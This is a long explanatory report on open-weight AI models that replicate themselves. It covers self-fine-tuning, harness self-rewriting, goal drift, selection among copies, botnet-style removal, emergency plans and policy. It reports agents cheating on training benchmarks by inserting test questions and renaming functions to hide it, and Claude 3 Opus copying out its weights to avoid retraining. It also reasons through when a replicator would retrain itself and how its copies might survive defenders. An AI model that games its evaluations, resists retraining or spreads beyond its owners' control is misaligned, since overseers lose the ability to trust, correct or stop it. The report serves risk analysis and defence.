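A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the add-on holds only 160,000, or 0.64% as many. The 16 is called the "rank", and a low rank limits how complicated a change the add-on can make.

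Training all of a model's weights with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the GPU must store each weight, its latest adjustment and a running record of earlier adjustments. A model with 27 billion parameters would need 432 GB, which is most of the memory in a server with eight H100s. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, so only the add-on needs these records. The original weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits and the add-on takes up about 3 GB, so the job can fit on one A100, which rents for $1–2 an hour. QLoRA stores the original weights at 4 bits, which reduces the total to about 17 GB. A gaming card could hold that, but the training texts would have to be short because training also needs memory for intermediate results.

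The finished add-on would be only about 350 MB, so copies with the same original weights could share an improvement in seconds. The add-on would be useless with any other model, because its numbers are corrections to one set of weights.

The riskiest step for an agent is replacing itself with the fine-tuned version. If that version is too damaged to work and nothing restores the old one, no agent is left to fix the problem.

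### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that automates much of this loop. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a set of statements that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on the passage and these statements using LoRA, then tests it with questions about the passage without providing the text. An outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best answers.

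Before training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of practice at writing self-edits, the model reached 47.0%. Using statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger closed model, raised accuracy to 46.3%. A small model can learn to write slightly better training material for itself than a stronger model provides, at least for simple facts.

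In a second test, a model with one billion parameters chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate was 20% before it practised choosing settings and 72.5% afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because the test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all of them.

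The researchers supplied the measure of success in both tests. Every passage came with questions and correct answers, and Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet learn from text that lacks them. They suggest that a model could write its own questions. Each self-edit also takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take four to six hours if run one at a time.

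A self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system, including one that rewrites the harness. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that both systems allow much less. In each, the model chooses only the data and settings for a training procedure that the researchers have fixed.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents far more freedom, although each agent trains a different model from the one it runs on. Each agent gets a small open model that has learned only to continue text, a benchmark on which to improve that model's score, an internet connection, and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. Pairing each of four models with each of seven benchmarks, which cover subjects from mathematics to health advice, makes 28 tasks. The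 GPU cost at most about $30 per task.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model with four billion parameters to write short Python functions. Before training, the model scored zero on 20 problems. Claude then found public coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test. The first training run used about 200,000 examples and hit a time limit after nearly six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed a missing-file error, and the model scored 28.7%. After a final run with 30,000 examples, it scored 37.3%.

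In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score across all tasks from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of these models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Without the agents' training, the models reached 18.1% when researchers included a few worked examples in the prompt.

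Scores have risen a lot since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four small models. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the untrained and official versions each agent closed.

| Model running the agent | Weights | Average score | Share of the difference made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen3-4B) | – | 4.5% | 0% |
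| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 19.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 27.5% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 30.3% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 30.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.5% | 79% |
| None (official Qwen3-4B) | – | 44.8% | 100% |

On the same calculation, Opus 4.6 narrowed the gap by 36% in March, though that figure covers all four small models. GLM-5, the best open model in March, narrowed it by about 15%. Open models have therefore become nearly as good at this as most closed ones.

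Agents do best when the target is narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol trained Qwen3-4B to score 93.5% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. But the agent only had to improve that one score, while a developer trains a model to be good at many things.

These results probably overstate how much an agent could improve its own model. The agents trained models far smaller than the ones they ran on, starting from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. A replicator's own model has had that training from its developer, so the easiest gains have already been made.

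Agents may also get better at training models through practice. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several recent methods improve the agent's workflow or its search for data. RSI-Dojo instead generates many training jobs for a model to practise on, so that the model's own weights encode the skill.

### Cheating on the test

An agent can raise a model's test score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating, and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. This checker flagged 23 cases among the agents they added later. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, was flagged in 12 of its 84 runs (14%). Opus put test questions into the training data and in one case renamed functions, which made the copying harder to spot. The open model MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of a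 science test, repeated ten times. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro never cheated.

Later tests designed to tempt agents found much higher rates of cheating. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and AI judges classed the final solution as cheating in 57.1% of their decisions. Prompting the agents to produce valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, cheated about eight percentage points more often with that prompt than without it.

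The newest closed models may cheat less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed cheating on five other benchmarks generally rose with successive model releases, then fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Cheating would hurt an agent that was training itself, because it might replace itself with a version that was no better, or worse. It could avoid this by judging each version on real results, such as how often it sets up a working replica, but this is slow. Suppose the old version succeeds in 33% of attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Air and colleagues' first round, and the new one succeeds in 43%. Reliably detecting the improvement would take about 370 attempts with each version. At 30 to 60 minutes per attempt, testing each version would take one to two weeks, unless many copies shared the work.

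### Downloading a better model instead

In one of the cheating cases, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a model and then submitted the official version, which anyone can download. For a replicator, using the official version would have been a sensible choice. To become more capable in general, a replicator would usually do best to wait for a developer to publish a stronger model.

Training a model to a high general standard requires material that is hard to get. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, explains that the first stage of training could draw on decades of public text, but the later stages need tasks for the model to practise on, and there is no comparable public supply of those. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, also describes the open tools for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as immature compared with those of leading companies.

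Feuer's team at Open Athena, a non-profit laboratory, trained a model with 67 billion parameters using only open data and code. By the team's own evaluation, it was 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A replicator would face the same limits with less computing power and no staff. Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the full post-training process is also becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources.

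Self-training makes more sense for removing a model's refusals or for adding skills that developers have no reason to teach, such as installing a model on one obscure type of device. If the replicator later moved to a new model, it would lose the fine-tuning but could reuse the training data.

### Rewriting the harness

An agent can also improve without changing any weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own harness. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

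The system starts with one simple coding agent. At each step, it picks an agent from its archive, usually one that has scored well and has few descendants. That agent reads records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and keeps it if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them.

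After 80 steps, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started trying a problem several times and picking the best answer, but the model's weights stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it would need much more computing power and make the system more complicated.

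The harness improvements still helped when the researchers swapped in a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. A replicator could therefore keep a better harness when it upgraded its model, whereas a LoRA add-on would stop working. A person can also read a change to the harness, but cannot easily tell what fine-tuning has done by looking at the weights.

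One run of the method took about two weeks and incurred large API bills. Researchers also supplied the benchmarks and fixed the rules for choosing which agents to build on. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds better tools for itself while working on a problem, without a separate practice period.

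For most replicators, rewriting the harness looks like a better first choice than fine-tuning, because it needs no training hardware and is easy to undo. Fine-tuning can teach a model things that no harness can supply, but it can also change how the model behaves in situations unrelated to the training.

### Two kinds of goal drift

An agent's goals can drift during a single long task, without training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them pursue another goal as a step towards the first. All the agents tended to drift more when the task was long, required them to adapt and pressured them to change course. One cause seems to be that as the record of past actions grows, the model increasingly continues the pattern in it instead of following the original instruction.

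Drift that comes from an agent's accumulated record is fairly easy to reverse. A fresh copy given the original instruction and an empty record returns to the original goal, unless notes from the earlier agent carry the drift along. Drift through training is more persistent because the change is in the weights, which every copy inherits.

Fine-tuning can change much more than the behaviour it targets. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. A replicator that trained on records of its own break-ins would be using somewhat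 similar data, so its behaviour might also change in ways unrelated to breaking in.

The effect is uneven, and researchers can partly predict it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different training schedules, but none improved the model's general behavior without making it learn the narrow task less well.

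Training on its own output can also make a model less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated. Safety declined in every model, and the losses added up over successive rounds. One agent avoided phishing websites before self-training but stopped doing so afterwards.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though its performance never collapsed completely. They had not tried to prevent this, and they suggest ways to reduce it. A replicator that repeatedly trained itself to break into machines might slowly lose other skills it needed, such as installing software.

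Training a model on its own output can help or harm it, depending largely on what else goes into the process. In SEAL, the model's statements were about real passages, and an outside answer key showed which statements had helped. Without such a check, errors accumulate. Hintze trained a new model from scratch on text sampled from the open model Qwen3-0.6B. After two billion tokens, the new model's margin over random guessing on a set of benchmarks was only about a third of Qwen's. It had retained the least about subjects that rarely appeared in Qwen's output.

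### Would an agent refuse to retrain itself?

An agent that foresaw these changes might avoid them. Suppose an agent's goal is to make its owner's shop succeed, and training might give it a different goal. The retrained agent might no longer work for the shop, so training could work against the agent's current goal. Omohundro used this reasoning to argue that agents would try to protect their goals as well as their survival. In tests, the prospect of harmful retraining led Claude 3 Opus to copy out its weights, which is consistent with this argument.

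The argument doesn't rule out retraining altogether, because a more capable agent is more likely to achieve its goal. Let p be the agent's chance of success now, q its chance after retraining if its goal survives, and s the chance that the goal does survive. If an agent with changed goals would be worthless to the present one, retraining is worthwhile when

s × q > p

An agent that could raise its chance of success from 10% to 30% by retraining should do so if its goal has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving the process, while an agent that could go only from 60% to 70% would need a chance above 86%. A weak replicator that is losing its machines therefore has more reason to take this risk than a secure one. An agent could also limit the risk by retraining only one of its copies.

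This calculation requires the agent to estimate s, which even professional researchers find difficult. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. It traced some unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived scenario, to the model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. An agent that picked harmless-looking data could therefore still pass on traits it had not noticed. An agent that understood this might refuse all retraining, but an overconfident one would go ahead.

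The agent may also not care whether fine-tuning changes its weights. If its lasting goal comes from a file in the harness, fine-tuning doesn't alter that file, and an agent told to make as many copies as possible may treat training as another way to do so. The fine-tuned model might follow the instruction less faithfully or interpret it differently, but the agent would see that as a loss only if it valued its own present interpretation.

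Finally, one agent's refusal to retrain itself doesn't stop other copies from doing so. If some copies retrain and become better at spreading, they could outnumber those that refuse, even if every copy began with the same wish to protect its goal.

### Selection among copies

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal survival. If copies of an agent fine-tuned themselves, their weights would vary, and each would pass its new weights unchanged to its own copies. Weights that led to more surviving copies would become more common, whatever the first agent's goal had been.

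As an invented example, suppose copies that still work on their original goal leave an average of 1.2 successors each, while copies that have dropped that goal and only spread leave 1.5. The ratio of the second kind to the first would grow by 25% every generation, even if no copy intended it. If there were initially one copy of the second kind for every thousand of the first, the two would be equal in number after about 31 generations, or about six weeks at the average pace in FakeCorp.

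Hintze showed that small language models can evolve. The smallest had thousands of parameters. Each model wrote out a program that trained its offspring, and any errors it made in writing the program were mutations. He let a population of 100 compete for a fixed amount of computing. Over 16 generations, the average share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92%. In a separate experiment, he selected a lineage for its skill at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one GPU.

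Anything that didn't affect survival tended to decay. One lineage carried 100 such facts, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them. A replicator's original goal could decay in the same way if it didn't help copies spread. The decay would be slower, because copying a file introduces no errors and only retraining or editing would change the goal.

Selection can also destroy a population. In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they replicated, without checking that their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took over, and the population died out in the next generation.

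His results also cast doubt on the idea that copies that retrain would win. In another set of experiments, each replicator copied its weights directly, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because a chance error in each had disabled the instruction that changed the weights. Copies with that error took over because none of their offspring suffered a fatal mutation, but these populations could no longer adapt.

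A line of AI agents might stop retraining if most attempts produced a worse agent. But fine-tuning is less haphazard than random mutation, because an agent can choose its training data and test the result before relying on it. A line that never changed its weights would also become less effective as defenders adapted, though it could still change its notes and harness.

Hintze concludes that teaching offspring from scratch still takes too much compute to be a way for large models to reproduce. Training the child of Qwen3-0.6B on two billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU. A better child, trained on ten billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days, and training 100 such children on one gaming card would take about four and a half years. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, the model he had enough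 compute to copy.

Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy would avoid most of this cost, because the copy would start with everything its parent had learned. Hintze describes a version in which each copy also inherits its parent's training data, with changes. He did not test it, and he knew of no one who had.

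## Could self-running open models be shut down?

Defenders could probably reduce a population of self-running open models to a small remnant, but they might never remove the last copies. Older malware has followed this pattern. The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, and its authors soon lost control of it, yet nearly a million machines still carried it six years later.

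### Why there is no off switch

AI companies are building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but these work only on models the companies run or accounts they manage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the login details an agent needs.

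These measures also depend on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs, but it never caught 20 of them.

None of these systems can reach an open model on someone else's machine. Guan and colleagues point out that even perfect controls at AI companies would not have slowed their worm, because it never used a company's service.

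Deleting the model from Hugging Face would not remove existing copies, but it would hinder a replicator that downloads its weights again for each new machine, an option Zhou and Freeman mention. The replicator would instead have to send the files from machines it already controlled, which is slower and gives investigators a trail from one copy to the next.

### Where defenders can act

Without an off switch, defenders have to remove copies machine by machine or take away something the copies need. What works depends on whether the replicator rents its machines, hijacks GPU servers or hijacks household devices.

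| Measure | Replicators it affects most | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and dividing networks | Those on seized servers, and on household devices that still get updates | Restarts, software that stops working, extra logins |
| Watching for large transfers and unexpected GPU use | Those on seized servers | Monitoring of employees' traffic, false alarms |
| Quarantine by internet providers | Those on household devices | Loss of internet access at home |
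| Identity checks and monitoring by cloud companies | Those on rented machines | Less privacy, delays, no service for people without the right documents |
| Freezing funds | Those on rented machines | Innocent customers locked out of their money |
| Police action across borders | Any with an operator or servers that police can find | Usually little, though police may seize a server that other people use |

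Patching makes more of a replicator's attempts fail. If each copy makes two more on average and patches protect over half of its potential targets, each copy will make fewer than one on average and the population will shrink. But it is difficult to get people to install patches. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that Conficker used before the worm appeared, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Conficker's creators then added ways to spread that the patch didn't block, including infected USB drives. An AI worm could make that kind of change without its creators' help.

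Guan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations use AI to find and fix the flaws in their own networks before a worm arrives. They also recommend dividing a network so that each machine can reach only a few others, and checking every request for access. Their worm needed about five days to reach half of FakeCorp, which would give a real company time to respond, though they expect faster models to shorten that time.

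The worm in FakeCorp was also easy to recognise because it left the same traces on each machine, such as repeated use of stolen login details. An attacker's version might hide these traces.

The model's use of computing power may be a more dependable sign. A company can compare the activity on its GPUs with the jobs its staff have started and investigate anything unexplained. Large file transfers are another sign, and experts interviewed by Live Science expected them to attract attention. Neither check is much use in a home, where nobody keeps a list of jobs and the transfers could be small, since each TV box in a group of 15 would hold less than a gigabyte of weights.

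The internet provider is often the only organisation that can both detect an infection on a household device and contact the owner. It can also quarantine the connection until the owner fixes the problem, but this is harsh on a family that relies on one connection for phone calls, work and schooling. A gentler version would block most traffic while allowing access to repair tools and emergency services.

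Asghari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that action by internet providers can make a significant difference. They compared Conficker infections in 62 countries, some of which had national centres that worked with providers to notify owners and help them clean their machines, but the centres had no visible effect on how fast infections fell. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* describes a provider that contacted one customer 36 times. Each time, the customer reported cleaning the computer, but the infection returned.

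This may understate what providers could do against an active threat. Conficker was already harmless by then, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers did not think dealing with it was worth the effort. Finland has had low infection rates for years, and its providers, telecoms regulator and national computer emergency team have worked together since 2005.

A replicator on rented machines is much easier to remove, because the cloud company can switch the machines off in minutes once it knows which customers are replicators. Identity checks at sign-up would help it find them, but an agent could use a stolen identity or find a person willing to open the account. In the AI Security Institute's tests, passing a financial service's identity checks was one of the tasks leading models did best.

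The checks don't have to be perfect, though. The number of copies renting servers shrinks if cloud companies close their accounts, on average, before a copy can save enough to pay for another, which took 28 days in the earlier example. Cloud companies would also need to share what they learned, or a copy that lost one account could open another elsewhere.

Freezing funds has a similar effect. A bank can block an account, and some companies that issue cryptocurrency tied to the dollar can freeze it in anyone's wallet. Nobody can freeze bitcoin that way, but an exchange can refuse to convert it. Losing funds would barely affect a replicator on hijacked machines, because it doesn't pay for computing.

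### What happened to earlier botnets

The machines infected with Conficker formed a botnet that its creators could control remotely. Each day the machines tried to contact 250 new internet addresses. The creators needed to control only one of these to send instructions, so defenders had to block all 250. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to do this. They pointed the addresses at their own servers, a technique called sinkholing, so that infected machines connected to those servers instead of the creators'.

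The botnet's creators responded with a version that used 50,000 addresses a day. The working group mostly kept up, but two small errors in March let the creators update part of the botnet. In April those machines began offering their owners a fake antivirus program for $50–100, and nearly a million people bought it. The creators later abandoned the botnet, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the antivirus fraud.

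Most of the harm therefore ended years before the infections did. Asghari and colleagues found that owners were removing Conficker even more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP. The remaining machines were still a danger, because whatever had let Conficker in could let in something else. According to The Register (2015), 12 million internet addresses contacted the sinkhole in six weeks, and about 284,000 of them also showed infection with GameOver Zeus, another botnet. (Addresses greatly overcount machines, because providers keep reassigning them.)

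Mirai, by contrast, lasted because its code became public. It appeared in 2016, took over cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords, and controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device soon caught it again if the password was unchanged. One of Mirai's creators published the code that September, and by the time the creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, other criminals were running their own versions. Open weights present the same difficulty, since arresting the first person to release a replicator does not stop anyone else from building one with the same model.

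Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, was used to start Kimwolf in October 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Kimwolf could infect devices inside home networks that would normally be shielded from the internet. In January 2026 the security company Synthient published the flaw Kimwolf was using, which slowed its spread somewhat. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reports.

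Defenders took about five months to disrupt Kimwolf, but some botnets last much longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation at the end of August 2026 against Sality, a botnet active since 2003. Sality had no central server to seize because the infected machines passed orders to one another. Investigators in four countries and the security company CrowdStrike still disrupted it by sinkholing (redirecting) that traffic and acting against websites linked to the botnet. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is now working with internet providers to notify the owners of infected machines.

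All these botnets relied on operators, so the infected machines got no new instructions once defenders cut the connection. A replica with its own model and a written goal could carry on without orders, so sinkholing would not stop it. Some replicators would still depend on connections to other machines. The copies on FakeCorp's weaker machines needed a GPU machine to do their reasoning, and a group of TV boxes can't run its model if the boxes lose contact with each other. Cutting those connections would stop many copies at once.

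### Suppression and eradication

Eradication means removing every copy, while suppression only requires defenders to remove copies faster than new ones appear, which means keeping the reproduction number (R) below 1.

As an invented example, suppose 100,000 copies each make a new one every ten days. If copies survive for five days on average, R is 0.5, and the population would fall to a single copy in under four months. If they survive for nine days on average, R is 0.9, and the same decline takes nearly three years. Small improvements in removal therefore matter a lot when R is close to 1.

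Real machines also differ in how long they would keep a copy. A company that monitors its computers closely may remove one within hours, while a forgotten TV box may keep one until somebody throws the box away. The number of copies would therefore fall quickly at first, then slowly, as the number of Conficker infections did.

Copies can also spread between different kinds of machine. Suppose each copy on a server makes 0.5 copies on other servers and 0.6 on household devices, and each copy on a household device makes 0.5 on other devices and 0.6 on servers. Neither group could sustain itself alone, but together each copy makes 1.1 more, so the population grows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar example for malicious instructions that pass between AI agents. With invented rates, the reproduction number (R) for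 the two groups combined was 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside contacts and stopping the instructions from persisting in their memory reduced it to 0.381. At that rate, a thousand infected agents would fall to fewer than one after eight generations.

Copies that survived on household devices would have little computing power. If defenders removed 99% of a botnet of two million TV boxes, the remaining 20,000 could run about 1,300 copies of the model that Zhou and Freeman tested. At the speed they measured, those copies would together produce 520 tokens a second, about a quarter of what 华尔街见闻's estimate implies for one H100. The devices could still flood a website with traffic, which requires no reasoning.

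Surviving AI agents would be more dangerous than surviving copies of the Conficker worm, which stayed the same after its creators abandoned it. Agents could read about a newly discovered software flaw and use it to start spreading again, or switch to a better model. Defenders would have to keep R below 1 for as long as any copies remained.

### Could anyone shut down a rogue AI?

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, thinks the time is close when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy out its weights and spread to thousands of computers around the world. Futurism quotes his reasoning from The Guardian.

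If shutting it down means removing every copy, he is probably right, and for an open model the point may already have passed. Defenders could not find every copy of the Conficker worm, even though it reported its location every day. Even if they removed every running copy of an open model, anyone with the weights could start a new one.

But thousands of computers would be a small botnet, and defenders have disrupted botnets of millions. Unlike a replicator, defenders can work openly, get court orders, switch off hardware and send a fix to millions of machines overnight. They can also use closed models that are months ahead of open ones at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in a workshop expected AI to make defenders better at finding and patching flaws, but also to make impersonation and other deception worse.

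Nouri (2025) argues in *To defend against malicious AI* that the United States should build AI systems that actively fight malicious ones. Such systems could search for copies of a malicious AI around the clock. They would help least where copies are already hardest to remove, because a security company has no general right to log in to a stranger's device, such as a TV box.

Ladish's claim would be much stronger for a system that could keep control of large numbers of GPUs when their owners tried to take them back, or that could hack better than the defenders' own AI. No open model has been shown to be able to do either.

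### Emergency plans

Several plans from 2025 and 2026 deal with a rogue AI that ordinary security work has failed to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response into containment, which cuts the AI off from what it needs, and neutralisation, which removes it. Lifting containment before neutralisation is complete would let surviving copies start again. The mildest measures isolate particular systems. Stronger ones shut down networks and deny access to computing. The most extreme shut down power supplies, even if this causes catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse. Small open models that steal computing and send spam would justify only the mildest measures.

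The extreme measures may not work anyway. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three for the research institute RAND:

- **Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space.** Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might shield many computers, while the damage to power grids could be enormous and other countries might think they were under nuclear attack.
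- **Shutting down the internet.** It has no central switch, and its traffic runs through more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. A shutdown would disrupt essential services and leave existing copies in place, and people would have to coordinate their removal without the internet.
- **Releasing other AI programs.** Some would compete with the rogue system for computing power and others would hunt its copies. Nobody has shown that these would work, and they could themselves get out of control.

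Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that countries need to plan together before a crisis.

A less destructive proposal is to build an off switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need better protection against tampering. Such chips could stop replicators running on new data-centre GPUs, but not on TV boxes or chips already sold. Every legitimate owner would also depend on the licence issuer to keep their chips working.

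Governments have made some preparations. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide is for companies that run AI services, so it would be of limited use against copies that no company runs. In the United States, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND has rehearsed a rogue-AI crisis four times with a simulated National Security Council.

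Deciding when to use an emergency plan is also difficult. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It adds that open models are harder to monitor for early signs because people can alter and run them with little oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The attack on Hugging Face would arguably put the world at level 2, but no government has committed to act when the level changes.

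The police, security companies and internet providers that dealt with Kimwolf and Sality would therefore probably be the first to respond to an outbreak of self-running open models. They already have the legal powers and contacts to act against malware, and they could start removing the models without first settling whether anyone had lost control of an AI.

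## What have governments and AI companies decided about this risk?

Several official documents identify self-replication as a danger, but only the European Union has attached legal duties to it, and those duties mostly apply to the largest models. US federal policy has favoured open weights since 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used to treat replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but no longer do.

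### The United States: monitoring, then encouragement

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. After receiving 332 public comments, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency compared restricting publication, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider restricting weights only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

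The NTIA mentioned replication in an endnote, as one way AI systems might evade human control. It called this an "as-yet speculative risk" because the agents of 2024 could not carry out complex tasks by themselves. It accepted that open models raise particular concerns, since people can remove their safeguards and run them with more permissions than the developer intended, but it considered the technology too new to discuss the risk in more depth.

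The agency also used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model gaining it. It advised that restrictions work best before any open model has the ability, because removing it afterwards may be impossible. The runway is now about three to seven months, depending on the measure. Open models have already replicated against easy targets in tests, so the runway for that ability has ended.

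President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encourages open models and leaves developers to decide whether to release them. It also directs CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate leading systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan does not mention replication.

Export rules have treated open weights more leniently than closed ones. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still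 help after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. An early draft extended this requirement to every copy of a model, which no publisher of open weights could have promised. After open-source developers objected, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, limited the requirement to models the developer controls.

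The final bill would therefore not have required anyone to stop a downloaded copy. It didn't use the word "replication", but it listed the "escape" of a model's weights among the incidents that developers might have to report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing partly that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The replication experiments give that objection some support, since a model with 27 billion parameters performed best among the open models Palisade tested.

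Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, whether open or closed, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

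Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. If a model copied itself across thousands of servers and only wasted their owners' electricity, its developer would probably not have to report it.

### Bills in Congress

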